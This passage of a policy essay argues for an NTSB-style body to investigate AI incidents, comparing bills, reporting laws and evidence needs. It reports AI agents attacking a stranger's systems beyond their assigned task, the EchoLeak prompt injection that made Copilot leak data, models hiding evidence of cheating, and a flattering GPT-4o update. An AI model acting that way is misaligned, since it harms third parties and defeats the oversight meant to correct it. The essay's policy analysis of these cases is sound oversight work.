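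Nguyen and colleagues go too far, though, when they treat the models' behaviour as simply the result of human decisions. Different models might respond differently to the same careless setup, and a company needs to know which ones will attack a stranger's systems. Wijk and colleagues found that agents joined the attack even though they recognised in their reasoning that it was outside their assigned task. A company that learned only that it should have acted on the June alert would miss this finding.

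Calling an AI agent "rogue" does not always excuse the company responsible for it. If OpenAI had reason to think its agents would ignore instructions, it had a stronger duty to isolate them and to stop when an alarm sounded.

The NTSB used both approaches in Tempe. It explained second by second why the software failed to recognise a pedestrian, and then why Uber relied mainly on one distracted person to guard against that failure. An equivalent inquiry at OpenAI would study the transcripts and interview the managers who resumed the tests on 7 July. Its investigators would also want to hear from the three researchers whom, according to Nguyen and colleagues, OpenAI fired after they raised alarms about its internal processes.

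## Proposals for an AI incident investigation body

The idea of an NTSB for software is about a decade old. In 2016 the computer scientist Ben Shneiderman argued that algorithms needed independent oversight, including expert analysis after failures. After AI agents broke into other organisations' computers in 2026, members of Congress and several research groups proposed more detailed plans.

### Two bills and three proposals

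Senator Ed Markey's Cybersecurity and AI Board of Investigations Act comes closest to copying the NTSB. ExecutiveGov, a trade publication, reports that it would create an independent, non-regulatory board with five members and subpoena power. The President would appoint the members and the Senate would confirm them, according to SC Media's *New bill proposes federal board to investigate AI-driven cyberattacks*.

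Representatives Morgan Luttrell, a Republican, and Ritchie Torres, a Democrat, introduced the ROOT CAUSE Act on 18 November 2026. Infosecurity Magazine reported that the bill would set up a National Cyber and AI Investigations Board inside the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps protect civilian government networks. Neither bill had become law by early December. Both will lapse unless Congress passes them before its term ends in January 2027.

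The other three plans come from research organisations. Mackenzie Arnold and Stephan Llerena of the Institute for Law & AI (LawAI) called for a federal investigator on the NTSB model, in an article that Common Dreams' *'Urgency Is Real'* (2026) quotes at length. GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a September 2026 policy brief by Zaheed Kara, makes seven recommendations for changing the reporting laws of American states and the EU. METR addressed its plan to AI companies. Its *Updates* dates the plan to 28 July 2026, the day before the researchers began their inquiry at OpenAI.

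| | Markey's bill | ROOT CAUSE Act | LawAI | GovAI | METR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Location | Independent federal body | Inside CISA | A federal body | State and EU reporting systems | No new body |
| Investigators | Five members chosen by the President and confirmed by the Senate | Board members under conflict-of-interest rules | Government experts | Independent investigators | Independent researchers, who lead or review |
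| Trigger | Major cyber incidents; also near misses and wider weaknesses | Major cyber incidents that meet published criteria, after a majority vote | Clear triggers in law | Sufficiently serious incidents and near misses | The worst incidents that companies log |
| Power to demand evidence | Subpoena | Rules on access to information | Power to compel documents and testimony | Rules on what developers must preserve | None; companies would grant access |
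| Companies and outside experts | Anyone may report near misses anonymously | Rules protecting sensitive material | Outside experts such as METR assist | Developers plan fixes and share lessons | Companies open models, data and staff to researchers |
| Liability | Board cannot regulate | Board cannot regulate, enforce or assign liability | Protection for some confidential information | Trial safe harbours for early, candid reports | Leaves the law as it is |
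| Publication | Public reports with recommendations | Recommendations; oversight by Congress | Investigators tell the public what happened | Lessons shared across the industry | Basic facts first, fuller findings later |

Both bills treat AI failures mainly as cyber incidents. This covers an agent that breaks into a company's servers, but not a chatbot that gives someone dangerous medical advice. Even the Hugging Face attack might be a borderline case under Markey's bill, which focuses on federal systems and critical infrastructure.

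The ROOT CAUSE Act has a problem with functional independence because it would put the investigation board inside CISA. In June 2026 CISA ordered civilian agencies to prioritise their software repairs by risk, according to ExecutiveGov. If hackers broke into an agency that had followed the order, the board would have to decide whether CISA's order was partly to blame. South Korea's investigators were in a similar position after the crash at Muan.

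The bill's effect on lawsuits is also unclear from the press coverage. Infosecurity Magazine reported that the board's reviews would not assign civil or criminal liability, which is the usual no-blame rule. ExecutiveGov reported that nobody would face liability based on the board's findings. The second version is much broader, and would be closer to the American bar on using NTSB reports in damages suits. Congress would need to specify which it meant, because company lawyers will check the rule before letting engineers talk to investigators.

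Markey's board would be more separate from other agencies, but the President could dismiss its members at will if the October 2026 ruling on the NTSB's Alvin Brown stands.

Some other plans give officials much more control. A July 2026 bill text from the U.S. Senate would have the Commerce Secretary set up an "Artificial Intelligence Risk Board" within 90 days. The Secretary and the heads of the government's standards institute and CISA would each choose at least one member. DHS's *A Bill to Establish the Cyber Safety Review Board* (2023) would similarly have established that board in law but kept it inside the department.

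### Britain's inspectors of self-driving vehicles

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 already provides for a narrower kind of AI investigator. It lets the transport secretary appoint inspectors to examine incidents involving vehicles authorised to drive themselves. The inspectors' purpose is to understand and reduce risks, not to establish blame or liability.

The same minister authorises the vehicles, so the inspectors could end up criticising their own department. Britain's air accident investigators have long worked inside that department too, which suggests the arrangement can work, though it depends on ministers not interfering in investigations.

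The narrow scope makes investigation much easier. An inspector can find the vehicle, and the Act requires every authorised vehicle to have a named organisation that is responsible for how it drives. General-purpose AI agents have no equivalent. One company may train the model, a second may build an agent from it and a third may give the agent its instructions, and it may be unclear which should have kept the records.

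### What investigators would need

Most of the evidence about an AI agent's behaviour is on computers belonging to its developer and the organisation using it. In *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025) listed the possible causes of an incident to work out which records an investigator would need. They divided the causes into faults in the system (such as bad training data), problems in its surroundings (such as a malicious web page) and errors in how the agent handled a task (such as misreading a request).

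They applied this to EchoLeak, a vulnerability in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an AI assistant for office work. An attacker could send an email with hidden instructions that led Copilot to reveal confidential data, without the user doing anything. Researchers reported the flaw and Microsoft fixed it. But outsiders could not tell whether Copilot had mistaken the hidden instructions for the user's own, or had recognised them as malicious and followed them anyway. The two failures would probably need different fixes. To find out which had occurred, an investigator would need the email, the prompts Copilot passed along internally, its reasoning, and a record of how Microsoft had changed its defences.

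Investigators therefore first need complete logs from every component of the agent, including the scaffolding, the ordinary software that passes information between the model and its tools. For example, a coding agent might leave a bug in place because the scaffolding never passed it the full error message. An investigator who had only the model's output could easily blame the model.

Companies may delete these logs before anyone knows they matter. When Ezell and colleagues wrote, Anthropic kept inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and for up to two years if it detected a breach of its usage policies. Anthropic and OpenAI offered approved customers agreements under which they normally stored nothing. Anthropic disclosed one of its 2026 break-ins about eight months after it happened, and could do so only because the test records had survived.

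Keeping all data for years would put people's privacy at risk. Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance*, warn that attackers can sometimes identify people from data that a company has tried to anonymise. Ezell and colleagues suggest that companies keep data for a default period, extend it when an incident needs investigation, and store data longer for agents that can spend money or reach sensitive accounts. This seems right, provided that an alarm automatically stops deletion, so that nobody has to decide whether to keep the data during a crisis.

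Investigators also can't assume that the logs are accurate. METR warned in October 2026 that AI systems were starting to cover up evidence of misbehaviour, and argued that companies should protect their monitoring tools as carefully as they protect their security. An agent's written reasoning may not reflect how it reached a decision. Ezell and colleagues cite research in which penalising a model for thinking about cheating led it to hide the behaviour. An investigator would therefore want to know how the developer had trained a model before trusting its transcripts. The victim's records are a useful check because the developer's agent is less likely to control them. Hugging Face, for example, counted about 17,600 automated actions over two and a half days in its own analysis, The Decoder reported.

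Investigators also need the exact version of the model involved and its settings, including the temperature, which controls how random its answers are. They can then rerun the event. A single rerun shows little because the model may behave differently each time, but a thousand could show how often it attacks a stranger's server and which instructions make that more likely. Crash investigators can't repeat a flight with the original aircraft and crew, so in this respect an AI investigation could be better than one in transport.

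That advantage disappears if the company deletes or disables the model, as OpenAI did with the one behind most of the agents in the Hugging Face attack. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026) surveyed forty AI governance instruments in the United States, Europe, China, South Korea and Vietnam, and found none that fully specifies what a company must preserve when it stops a system. An order to shut down a dangerous model should also require the company to keep a sealed copy.

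Staff interviews and change logs are necessary because a model's behaviour can puzzle even its developer. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o excessively flattering. The company's best explanation was that several changes that had each looked beneficial may have combined to cause the problem. An investigator could identify those changes from a change log, but only the staff could explain why they had tested the changes separately or what warnings they had dismissed.

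Training data is the most difficult evidence to obtain and use. METR wants investigators to search it with AI classifiers to find out how often similar misbehaviour occurred during training, and whether training rewarded it. For the most thorough investigations, it suggests ablation tests, in which researchers remove part of the training data to see whether the behaviour changes. These tests could be very expensive for a large model, so an investigation body would need to reserve them for the worst cases. METR acknowledges that a full inquiry could take weeks or months.

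### What companies have to report

An investigator with all these powers would still need to find out that an incident had happened. The Hugging Face attack is a good test of the reporting laws and the bills that would add to them.

| Law or bill | What triggers a report | Deadline | Would it have covered the attack? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Death or serious harm to health; serious, irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure; breach of fundamental rights obligations; serious harm to property or the environment | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | Doubtful, though OpenAI notified EU authorities |
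| California's SB 53 | Harm from a catastrophic risk; death or injury after loss of control or theft of a model; some deception of the developer | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | No, according to state officials |
| AI Kill Switch Act (bill) | Incidents outside structured testing, in systems offered to others | 15 days | No |
| AI Incident Reporting Act (bill) | Attempts to evade oversight or resist shutdown; theft of a model; dangerous capabilities | 7 days | Probably |

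The EU's definition is awkward because legislators wrote it for finished AI systems and did not adapt it when they added rules for the underlying models. LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We’re Lucky* concludes that serious harm to property or the environment is the only part of the definition that could plausibly apply to the Hugging Face attack. California counts loss of control only if it kills or injures someone, and New York has adopted the same definition.

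The AI Kill Switch Act may not cover the attack that OpenAI disclosed two days before Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced the bill. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026), the bill excludes incidents in structured testing and covers only systems that a company offers to others. The attack began in a test and involved a model that OpenAI had not released.

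The exclusion makes some sense for misbehaviour that stays inside the test environment, because tests are meant to provoke bad behaviour safely and a regulator does not need a report each time one does. A better rule would keep that exclusion but require a report of anything that reaches a real system.

GovAI goes further and would require reports of near misses and of incidents during training, evaluation and internal use. Moran's other bill, the AI Incident Reporting Act, comes close to this. The Gladewater Mirror's *Moran introduces AI Incident Reporting Act to keep tabs on artificial intelligence* sets out the bill's list of reportable events, which includes several in which nobody has yet been harmed. The Commerce Department would have to tell congressional leaders about the most serious events within 48 hours.

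Incident reports alone would not explain what went wrong. The EU does not require incidents to be independently investigated, and developers do not have to share what they learn with each other. According to LawAI (2026), Arnold argued at an August 2026 event that reporting should be mandatory and come with the ability to investigate. But each extra category of report takes up officials' time, as Sidhu and colleagues note, and trivial near misses could overwhelm a small agency.

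Confidential voluntary reporting is probably the best way to handle less serious incidents. ARI's *Establishing an AI Incident Reporting Database* (2025) proposed a government hub, modelled partly on American aviation's confidential reporting system, that would let contributors reveal their identity only to the hub's staff. Markey's bill also includes an anonymised scheme. An engineer might use either to report a close call that her company had decided not to mention.

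### How far the comparison with transport holds

Neutral AI experts are scarce, which is a possible objection to using the NTSB model for AI. The people who best understand an advanced model mostly work for its developer, used to work there, or rely on the developer for access. Aviation has much the same problem, and the party system is a workable answer to it. Governments may find it harder to hire staff who can judge what the companies' engineers tell them. METR raised commitments of around $71 million in six months of 2026, about five times what the US Chemical Safety Board receives in a year. One of the bills that House Republicans introduced alongside the ROOT CAUSE Act would start a pilot programme to bring specialists from laboratories, universities and companies into CISA, which would help if it paid enough.

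Government experts would not always be neutral either. Britain's AI Security Institute, which tests models for the government, was among the organisations that announced serious containment failures in the summer of 2026. An investigation body would need to be separate from public testers as well as companies.

Commercial secrecy is a smaller obstacle than it seems, since the NTSB already handles aircraft makers' secrets. But model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) need more protection than engine drawings, because a thief can run a stolen model almost immediately but would still have to build the engine. METR had two security incidents in 2026. Attackers stole a key that gave access to public models, and later probed METR's systems, though METR believes they reached nothing sensitive. Investigators should therefore do as much of their work as possible on the company's premises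 or through restricted connections, as Ezell and colleagues suggest, and leave the weights where they are.

Speed is another concern. The R Street Institute's *Can NTSB-style oversight work for cybersecurity?* quotes Tatyana Bolton of the think tank as saying, before the Cyber Safety Review Board began work, that "the timelines alone" made a cyber NTSB almost impossible. The fast turnover of AI models is a good reason to publish early findings, and METR suggests narrower first inquiries for that purpose. It is a weaker reason not to investigate at all, because a company's practices outlast its models. If OpenAI resumed dangerous tests because its staff lacked the authority to stop them, that lack of authority would still be worth fixing after the model involved had been replaced.

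The most serious of these objections is that AI incidents lack visible wreckage. An airliner crash is obvious, but Hugging Face stopped the July intrusion without knowing where it came from. Sidhu and colleagues cite a study of generative AI cloud services in which people rather than automated monitors reported 38.3% of the incidents. Perez used two language models to classify about 1,400 reported cases of AI harm and found that nobody stopped the system in roughly 80% of the 1,213 cases he kept. Language models can misclassify cases, and reported cases may not be typical, but the result suggests that many AI incidents have no clear end at which someone could secure the evidence.

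GovAI's recommendation to make agents easier to trace to their operators would help with break-ins but do little for harms that people notice only in aggregate. If a recruitment program rejects slightly too many older applicants, for example, no single rejection looks like an accident. The English health investigator's method of studying one type of problem across many organisations would be a better model for investigating such harms than the NTSB's go team.

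AI incidents also cross borders more easily than rail accidents do. According to SC Media, OpenAI confirmed that its agents had accessed a statistics portal used by Australia's social services agency. Annex 13's system of accredited representatives partly addresses this problem, but the country where the accident happened normally leads the investigation, and it usually has the wreckage. Australia would have the portal's logs, while the model, its reasoning and the staff who ran it would be in the United States. It would make more sense for the developer's country to lead and be required to admit investigators from the countries where the harm occurred. Australians might reasonably worry that Americans would protect an American company, so their representative should have the right to attach a dissent to the report, as Annex 13 allows for comments that the investigators reject.

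### Who could be a party

Sidhu and colleagues point out that no single organisation can see every sign of an AI incident. Suppose a malicious web page tricks a retailer's purchasing agent into paying a fraudster. The model's developer has the training records and perhaps the agent's reasoning. The retailer knows what instructions and spending limits it set. A supplier who never received the money has the emails and invoices. An outside evaluator may have tested the model for this weakness and told the developer about it.

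All four could qualify as parties under the NTSB's test. The investigator could then set up groups for the model, the retailer's software, the payments and the earlier testing, each with a government chair. Every party should hand over its original logs before it sees anyone else's, so that none can fit its account to the others.

The developer's engineers would have to help run the model, because outsiders might set it up wrongly. But the investigator should choose the prompts and keep the results. Otherwise the developer could rerun the event in a way that happened to go well.

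An AI incident investigation body would need to treat victims better than American air investigations do. The NTSB bans claimants' representatives, and applying that ban too broadly to AI could exclude the security staff of a company like Hugging Face, which might sue but holds some of the best evidence. Those staff should be able to join an investigation if they sign the usual undertaking not to prepare a lawsuit while taking part.

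An investigation body would need a separate rule for evaluators that have already tested the model involved. METR published a summary of its tests of GPT-5.6 Sol on 26 June 2026, weeks before agents running that model took part in the attack on Hugging Face. There is no sign that METR's testing affected its later inquiry into the attack, but an evaluator in that position has some interest in whether its tests missed a warning. In a formal investigation, the evaluator should be a party, so it would share its test results and leave before the analysis. Other experts could then advise the investigators.

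It would be safer to draw such experts from universities and public laboratories, as the NTSB did for its panel on the USAir crash, than from rival developers. Rivals understand the technology and would be motivated to find a competitor's mistakes, but they would also learn the competitor's secrets.

### Leaving it to a regulator

One argument for putting AI investigations inside a regulator is that experts are scarce. If only a few dozen people in government can interpret an agent's transcripts, dividing them between two bodies could leave both with too few. A regulator can also act on what it finds. Under the AI Kill Switch Act, the Department of Homeland Security could order a company to slow or shut down a system, and a company that defied an emergency order could face penalties of up to $20 million a day.

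Several bills take this or a similar approach. *Congress moves at tech pace* describes the FRONTIER Act, which covers transparency, independent evaluation and incident reporting. Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced it on 23 July with four co-sponsors from both parties. A more modest proposal, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 9333*, would have the standards institute and CISA collect voluntary reports of flaws in AI systems.

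Existing authorities can also start immediately. Senator Josh Hawley sent OpenAI 16 questions about the attack and asked for answers by 1 October, according to IAPP's *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress AI focus* (2026). Bolton thought the government would gain most from having the agencies that respond to cyber incidents work from the same plan before it created new agencies. That advice is sensible for the first few days, when someone has to stop the attack and warn other victims, but it helps less in the following months, when someone has to work out why the attack happened. Investigators would also need the company's logs, since written answers to a senator can't replace them.

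The main argument against a regulator has become stronger, because the American government now influences which models companies release. Perez reports that on 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from two of its most capable models. Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew the models from everyone. It restored public access on 1 July, after training a safeguard against the weakness that worried officials. OpenAI delayed GPT-5.6 at the government's request that summer.

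If one of those models later caused a disaster, investigators would have to examine whether the government was right to let it return. An investigator inside the Commerce Department would be judging its own department's decision, possibly one made by colleagues. The AI Risk Board would have the same conflict of interest because it would depend on the Commerce Secretary.

Arnold and Llerena's proposal deals with the complaint about duplication by limiting safety investigations to one agency, which would have priority over others. Congress could extend the NTSB's remit, which already includes self-driving cars, but without more money the NTSB would have to take staff off crash investigations to investigate AI agents. Alternatively, a small separate board could share the NTSB's training and procedures while hiring its own technical staff. In either case, the regulator would need immediate access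 to any finding that warranted a shutdown, and the investigators would need a firm rule against passing on what witnesses had told them in confidence.
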